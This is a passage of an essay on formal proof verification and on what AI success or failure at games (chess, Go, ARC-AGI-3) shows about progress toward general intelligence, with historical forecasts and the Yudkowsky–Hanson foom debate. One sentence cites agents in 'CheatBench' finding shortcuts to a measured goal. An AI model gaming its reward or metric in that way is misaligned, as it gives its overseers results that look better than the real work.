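The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, along with materials for verifying it. The previous limit was 240. A formal version of this theorem could be that for every number N, there are primes p and q such that N < p < q and q − p ≤ 186.

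Small changes would make that statement nearly worthless. If it had p ≤ q in place of p < q, then p and q could be the same prime, and a student could prove it. Without the condition that both are greater than N, the primes 3 and 5 would be enough to prove it. Requiring only that p and q are different would also be too weak. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 101 − 1,009 is 0 and any pair in the wrong order would satisfy the limit. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of any of these statements.

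Somebody who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. In mathematics this is usually manageable. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, but the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Programmers can similarly prove that software meets its specification, though the specification may be long and contain mistakes. The specification for a program that decides whether contracts are valid would have to include a formal definition of a valid contract, which lawyers have never agreed on.

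## What success at games says about the future of AI

Since the 1950s people have treated game-playing machines as a sign of what other machines will soon do. Written out in full, the argument has three steps:

1. People need general intelligence to play chess, or Go, at the highest level.
2. A machine that plays at that level therefore has general intelligence, or most of it.
3. Machines will therefore soon be able to do most other things that people do.

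In people, skill at chess is some evidence of general ability, since chess players tend to score higher than others on tests of mental ability. But a machine may find the same moves without that general ability, just as a calculator can multiply without being able to decide when multiplication is useful. Even a machine with the right abilities might need decades to apply them elsewhere, and a game result doesn't show how long that would take.

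In 1997, a New York Times journalist wrote that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, the same journalist wrote, in an article reprinted by Deccan Herald, that this no longer seemed so true. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained that AlphaGo could not generalise even to similar games with different rules.

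Such changes of mind can look like changing the standard after a machine has met it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess, long treated as a measure of thinking, mattered less in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But some people had predicted beforehand when a machine would win, or what kind of machine it would have to be.

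### Simon and Newell in 1957, Hofstadter in 1979

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave an address he had written with Allen Newell, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that computers would also prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

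Simon and Newell expected computers to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind within a "visible future", to which they gave no date. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their reasoning at length. They distinguished well-structured problems, which known calculations can solve, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, where an executive is looking for words rather than numbers. They believed they were starting to understand how people solve ill-structured problems, and their own program had already found proofs of mathematical theorems.

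Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so the chess forecast took about 40 years to come true instead of ten. The wider expectation didn't come true with it. Deep Blue won mainly by examining huge numbers of moves, and like the computers of 1957, it couldn't draft a sick-leave policy. Language models can draft one today, but they learned to do so from text and use almost nothing from Deep Blue. Computers had certainly proved an important new theorem by 2026.

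Simon later called the predictions a highly successful exercise in futurology and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). This is fair if the direction of progress is what matters, but the predicted date was off by three decades.

Douglas Hofstadter made almost the opposite forecast in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that no program made only for chess would ever beat everyone. A program that did, he thought, would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. This is a clear, falsifiable version of the argument's second step.

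In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue refuted this. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that the machine could not answer elementary questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. But Davis thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because in the 1996 match, which Kasparov won, Kasparov stepped back from the individual moves, worked out where Deep Blue was weak and exploited it. Kellin Pelrine later beat the Go program KataGo in much the same way.

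The conversational programs Hofstadter imagined now exist. Language models can discuss poetry and answer the question about the bishop, but the best of them still lose to chess masters.

### Forecasts made before AlphaGo

Go seemed harder for computers than chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, because an intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within months. According to *AlphaGo*, Google Research's January 2016 announcement of the program, experts had expected it to take at least another ten years for a computer to beat a top professional.

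Miles Brundage, who studies AI progress, disputed this in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* in March 2016, on the eve of the match with Lee. He objected that nobody had surveyed experts properly and that several of them had expected an earlier date. Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program, had not. Information Processing (2014), a blog, quotes a magazine interview in which Coulom guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like making predictions. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had said much the same in 2007. After AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the solution of checkers, told Scientific American that it might reach the very top within a year or two.

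| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait until March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | 100 years or more | 19 years |
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | about 10 years | 9 years |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | 4 years | 5 years |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | about 10 years | 2 years |
| Michael Bowling | early 2015 | 5 years at most | about 1 year |
| Jonathan Schaeffer | early 2016 | 1 or 2 years | about 2 months |

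"About ten years" was an excellent forecast in 2007 and a poor one in 2014. Yamashita did well because he extended the trend in the measured strength of Go programs, while Hut reasoned from how bad the programs were at the time. Others could have drawn the same line. In 2012 the best programs were about five handicap stones weaker than the top professionals and were gaining roughly one stone a year, which pointed to 2017. Yet when a moderator polled an audience of eminent computer scientists that June, only one person seems to have expected a computer to win in less than ten years. (The options were confusingly worded, so some of the others may have meant something similar.)

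These are only a handful of forecasts, and people may remember the striking ones best. Still, they suggest that a trend in results is a better guide than an opinion about what sort of mind a game requires. But Yamashita's trend line could predict only Go. Forecasting general ability in the same way requires an accepted measure of it, and the available measures, such as METR's time horizons, depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

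### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a better design could produce very rapid gains, while Hanson thought capable systems would need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, which companies across the economy would develop gradually.

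AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side of the debate. The program had become stronger when its designers discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. One laboratory had done this with a simple design and without buying parts from specialists. About two years earlier, no program had come close to beating a professional. Computer Go had since risen far above any human level without any program needing to redesign itself.

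Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was not general and that Go is a closed system in which self-play is possible. He argued that if progress had to be slow and piecemeal even for general systems, narrow ones should not be advancing as fast as AlphaGo did. He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman results. Computers sort lists and fit lines to data far better than people do, and the same tools work in many fields. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of these tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part. He argued that foom depended on how fast one system could improve across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He considered progress slow when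 averaged over all tasks, and thought human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

Hanson argued in an earlier Overcoming Bias post, *How different AGI software*, that innovation comes mostly in many small lumps and only rarely in big ones. One big lump in Go is compatible with that. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big lumps of innovation that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind.

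Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed partly about how much evidence one result can provide. Suppose someone thought a success like AlphaGo Zero's was 60% likely if simple methods are enough for general intelligence, and 40% likely if they aren't. Seeing that success should multiply the odds that simple methods are enough by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which would move an undecided person from 50% to 60%. Yudkowsky's argument requires a much larger ratio, which is hard to justify because Hanson's view allowed for powerful narrow tools.

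Language models have since provided better evidence, though not all of it favours one side. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple standard design with a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs. That counts against Hanson's belief that breadth requires complexity, and "centuries" now looks far too long. Yudkowsky has said that general systems turned out to need even less complexity than he expected.

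However, language models became general by absorbing human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero succeeded without. No laboratory has gained a large lead, either. In November 2026 the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were within three points of one another on ARC-AGI-3, and each had reached that level through a long series of releases. This looks more like the gradual, competitive progress Hanson described.

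### How long machines took to pass people

Yudkowsky had also argued that the gap between an average person and a genius is small compared with the gap between an animal and a person. If so, AI should move quickly through the range of human ability. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) compared this prediction with data from the researcher Katja Grace, which showed that computers took decades to go from mediocre to brilliant in one field after another.

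Grace's organisation later published more of these histories, including one much shorter case, ImageNet, a test in which programs identify what is in a photograph (AI Impacts, 2020).

| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | superhuman, 2006 | about 49 years |
| Checkers | beginner, about 1956 | about the level of the best human, 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | superhuman, 2017 | over 30 years |
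| StarCraft | beginner, 1998 | high professional, 2018 | about 21 years |
| ImageNet | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |

The dates are less certain than they look. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957 with a rating of about 800, taken from an unsourced graph. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. Those ratings come from separate rating pools, so the 51-point gap can't show which of them was stronger. Ending with Deep Blue's victory in 1997 instead shortens the span from 49 years to 40.

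The date when AI surpassed the best human Go player depends on a chain of results. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and a version announced that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reasons that the October version would therefore win most games against Ke if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against him. This follows from the Elo formula, in which an 89% score corresponds to a lead of about 363 points. The argument assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to another. KataGo's losses show that this isn't always true, but there is little reason to doubt it here.

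The checkers data are weaker still. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) calls them somewhat unreliable, and partly infers the early program's level from its effect on IBM's share price. For StarCraft, a fast-moving war game, Korzekwa (2020) warns in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* that DeepMind's AlphaStar compares less well with people if it can't give commands faster than they can.

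Programs took decades to cross the range of human skill in the older games. They crossed it faster in games that programmers took up later, perhaps because those programmers started with better computers. Brundage's analysis of AlphaGo supports this explanation. AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2200 to well over 3000, the difference between an amateur and a professional, as DeepMind gave it more hardware. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, the same algorithm might have jumped from amateur to superhuman in one step.

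A field can therefore take thirty years to cross a range of skill that a single program crosses in three days. Those thirty years include time spent waiting for faster chips and inventing new methods, as well as long periods when few people were working on the problem. Grace's data are a better guide than AlphaGo Zero to when an ability will arrive if no one has yet found a method, but the reverse is true once someone has a method and can pay for much more computing power. AI also crossed the human range quickly in Atari games, where Brundage found that its average score was close to human performance only around 2014 and 2015 before rising far above it.

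Language models have improved at chess faster than the early engines did. On the engine-anchored ranking, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (September 2023) is rated 1643 and Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) is rated 2243, a gain of about 190 points a year. Chess programs gained 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006. If the language models' pace held, one would reach Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 in 2030.

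But OpenAI's models have gotten both better and worse at chess, which gives little reason to think that the pace will hold. A company could probably make the forecast wrong within a year by training a model heavily on chess, but a company that saw no reason to do so might never reach Carlsen's level. The comparison is also unfair to the early engines, whose programmers had far slower machines and no game databases of today's size.

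### When failure at a game misleads

People just as often argue the opposite, that general intelligence must be a long way off because a child can learn a simple game in minutes and the best AI cannot.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, ordinary people could solve its unfamiliar games, but the best models scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% with a harness that kept its reasoning. Anyone who had concluded in March that models would need years to learn unfamiliar games would have been wrong within six months.

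Failure at a familiar game was also a poor guide to what AI would do next. GPT-5.5 played chess at random in April 2026, a month before another OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) gives a broader reason for caution. It reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI systems could then do. The table did not include answering questions, programming or mathematics, which were among AI's most important abilities by 2025. People who forecast by extending a list of current abilities will miss new ones.

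A failure is better evidence of a real difficulty if skilled people have tried hard to correct it. The low scores in March came from a new test that developers had barely had time to work on, and some came from a harness that deleted the models' reasoning. KataGo's weakness against cyclic attacks is much better evidence because it has lasted since 2022, although its developers have trained against it for years. But it is evidence about one program, not AI as a whole.

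The high score on ARC-AGI-3 in September doesn't support the original argument either. It can't show that general intelligence has nearly arrived if the low score in March was poor evidence of how far away it was.

### Learning from experience or from more text

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect the methods of game programs to become central to AI again. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that language models have used up most of the best human data, and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know. They predict that future systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and that this experience will eventually dwarf the human data.

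Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Outside mathematics, they imagine agents that learn over months or years from measurements of the world. A health assistant might be rewarded for improvements in a user's sleep and heart rate, and a teaching assistant for exam results. They also expect such agents to develop ways of reasoning that people don't use.

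AlphaGo Zero is the obvious precedent for AI that learns from its own experience, because it overtook a network trained on human games. But most of life lacks the exact simulator, easy repetition and clear results that made its training possible. A health assistant gets only one night of sleep data from each user per day. With a million users, it would collect as many nights of data in six and a half weeks as AlphaZero played games of chess, so quantity alone may not be the obstacle. The difficulty is that users differ, nobody can replay a night with different advice, and a better reading from a sleep tracker does not always mean better health. The agents in *CheatBench* show how readily a system can find a shortcut to a measured goal.

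On the other view, scaled language models will incorporate these methods. Human text will remain the foundation because it gives a model working knowledge of almost everything before it has acted. Developers will add reinforcement learning, and models will search by writing out possibilities and will write a simulator or game engine when they need one. AlphaZero's successors would then be programs that a language model writes or calls, and no longer a rival route to general intelligence.

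So far, the leading models fit parts of both accounts. They have advanced most where a computer can check the results, as Silver and Sutton would expect. But the small language models that learned from games in experiments also relied on what they had already learned from text, and much of the gain came from using that knowledge better. Language models can already write strong game-playing programs for a couple of dollars, as the second account predicts, while their own chess is still far from superhuman.

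The two views differ most clearly on whether human text will eventually become a handicap, as human games did for AlphaGo. If a general system that learned mostly from its own actions overtook one trained on text with the same computing power, that would settle the question in favour of Silver and Sutton. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the leading companies are moving that way, because the companies don't publish how they divide training between predicting text and reinforcement learning.
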